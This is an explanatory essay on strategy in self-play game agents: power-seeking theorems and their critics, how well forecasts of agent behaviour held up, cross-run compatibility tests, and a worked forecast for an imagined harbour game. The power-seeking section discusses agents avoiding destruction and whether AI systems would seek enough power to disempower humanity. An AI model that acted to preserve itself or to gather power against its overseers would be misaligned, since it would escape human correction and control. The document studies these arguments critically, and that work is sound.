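Here s is the position, γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards. Suppose γ is close to 1, so that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and the agent can settle in any one of n final positions, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its power is then about n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one final position, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

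An agent that has been destroyed has no options left, so most rewards favour survival. In Pac-Man, for instance, the best long-run policies tend to avoid dying under most possible rewards, including ones unrelated to the normal score.

This gives some reason to expect economic play. A player with a good income can later build a large army, set up a second base or explore the map at length. Agents rewarded for winning, surviving or exploring would therefore all have a use for workers.

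But the proof assumes that the agent has an optimal policy in an environment with a finite number of situations, all of which it can fully observe. Some of the most widely applicable results also assume that the agent optimizes only its long-run average reward. The proof therefore doesn't cover StarCraft II, which hides much of the map, or most learned policies, which aren't optimal. A chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies.

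Even under these assumptions, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents tend to gather resources. They also show that the option that gives more power can be best for only a minority of rewards. In their example, one route leads to three final positions and another leads to two of the same three. The first route gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of random rewards.

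Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that power is useful for many goals but doubts that this predicts much. We often cannot say which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. In a strategy game, ten soldiers allow an attack now and ten workers allow a larger one later, and neither choice allows everything the other does. Knowing that power is useful therefore does not settle when a player should stop buying workers. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control.

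Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also considers agents with randomly chosen desires. It finds that rational agents would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires, which is different from a general tendency to gather resources. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, buying a worker may raise the chance of winning compared with buying nothing, but lower it compared with buying a guard.

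In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that something can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He mainly argues that existing theorems do not establish that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. His objection is weaker for a game agent rewarded only for winning, which has no competing goals.

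None of this favours human play in particular. Driving on the left and driving on the right are mirror images and lead to the same destinations, so keeping options open gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true of hint codes in Hanabi. Efficient play can also take forms that people would not choose, since the limits of human hands and attention are not part of the argument.

The Generals.io agent never captured a castle, which shows that economic play may not appear either if opponents attack too often or training leaves the agent stuck in another style.

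### How good forecasts have been

Most of the explanations in the earlier sections were proposed after the agents' behavior was known. The explanations for the early group fights in Dota 2, the late learning of ladders in Go and the early rushes in StarCraft II are all plausible, but they were found this way. Predicting behavior before training is a better test of an explanation, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

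A few researchers did describe what they had expected. OpenAI's team did not foresee box riding in hide-and-seek, or how the hiders would protect their food. Facebook's researchers overestimated how much sooner their Go program would learn the endgame than the opening. In all three cases, the researchers knew the rules and the training method in detail.

Predictions based on mathematics have done better. Other-play agents all chose the 0.9-point lever, and separately trained off-belief agents worked well together in Hanabi, as the theory behind each method implies. But the designers chose these methods to produce predictable behaviour, so we can infer little from this success about ordinary self-play.

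Early versions of an agent predict some traits of the finished one better than others. In chess, AlphaZero's piece values were close to those in books after about an eighth of its training, and an observer could reasonably have expected them to stay there. Style is harder to predict. The capture-the-flag agent and Leela Zero both moved away from human habits later in training, so someone who had studied only their early versions would have overestimated how human the final agents would look.

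Smaller versions of a problem can also mislead. AlphaZero's method performed much better on Nim with five heaps than with seven. The published results of AlphaStar's shorter test runs measure only playing strength, so they cannot show whether the strategies would be the same at full scale.

Researchers can learn more by repeating a run with different random numbers. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents several times in small simulated worlds, changing only the random starting point. They then paired agents from different runs and calculated

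loss = (D − O)/D

where D is the average combined score of agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different runs.

In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting another twice with a beam of light. On the smallest map, the combined score fell from 30.44 to 20.03 when the agents came from different training runs, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, where agents could see less of what was happening, the loss was 72%. When the agents only had to collect apples, or each had to find its own way to a destination, the loss was at most about 2%.

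The laser tag agents had the same rules, rewards and training method, so chance alone made them learn incompatible habits. The combined score adds both agents' points, so a lower score means fewer successful tags, not that one agent beat the other.

Lanctot and colleagues also trained agents against a mixture of other policies, which reduced the loss to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest. Pairing agents from separate training runs is a useful test before a trial with people. An agent that cannot play with another trained in exactly the same way will probably have trouble with a person too. Good results between runs are less informative, since all the runs may share habits that people lack.

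### A forecast for an imagined game

Suppose two players each own a harbour and start with 10 coins. A fishing boat costs 10 coins and earns 1 coin per turn. A warship also costs 10 coins and needs 20 turns to reach the other harbour. If equal fleets meet at a harbour, the defender wins. A player who loses their harbour loses the game. Players cannot see each other's purchases.

A designer trains an agent by self-play, starting from random moves, with a reward only for winning or losing and no discounting. The simulator is fast enough to run billions of turns.

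We can work out part of the result in advance. A player who rushes buys a warship on turn 1, and it arrives on turn 21. An opponent who buys a fishing boat on turn 1 has earned 10 coins by turn 11 and can buy a second boat. The two boats earn another 10 coins by turn 16, enough for a warship to guard the harbour. The defender wins the battle and has two boats left, while the rusher has nothing.

If the crossing took 5 turns, the rusher would arrive on turn 6, when the opponent has 5 coins and no warship. The rush starts to fail once the crossing takes 10 turns, because a single fishing boat then earns enough to buy a guard in time.

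In a team version, two allied players also have to steer their boats past each other in a narrow channel. They can both keep left or both keep right, and nothing on the map favours either side.

The percentages below are rough judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Question | Forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final strength | The agent beats strong human players | 85% |
| Weaknesses | Prepared opponents can still find a way to beat it repeatedly | 75% |
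| Broad strategy | It builds a fishing fleet before any large attack | 90% |
| Order of discovery | It learns to attack before it learns to build a fleet | 60% |
| Passing an ally, without human data | It keeps to the side that people use | 50% |
| Passing an ally, with a little human data and human regularisation | It keeps to the side that people use | 90% |

The forecast for strength depends on the game being simple. With only two things to buy, random play will sometimes produce a successful attack or a small fleet, as in Generals.io. The forecast would be much less certain with dozens of ships and buildings, because the StarCraft II agent trained without human data never became strong.

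The forecast for economic play comes mainly from the arithmetic, so it would change with the rules. If a crossing took 9 to 11 turns, the forecast would be little better than a guess, because a small mistake in defence could decide the game. Even with a 20-turn crossing, we could not predict how many boats the agent will buy before its first warship. That number depends on how often its opponents attack, and it may differ between separate runs.

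The order in which strategies appear is harder to predict. Attacking should work well early in training, when most opponents leave their harbours empty, but an untrained agent may rarely send a warship all the way to an enemy harbour. If the designer starts the harbours close together to help the agent learn, it is much more likely to learn attacking first, but that would be weak evidence about the full-size game.

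The 50% for passing an ally reflects the symmetry of the channel, and more training would not improve it. The designer could train five small agents with different random numbers and see which side each one chooses. If chance alone decides, all five will choose the same side in only 1 of 16 cases:

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

Five matching choices would suggest that something in the simulator or the training method favours that side. The designer would have to watch people play to find out whether they use that side too.
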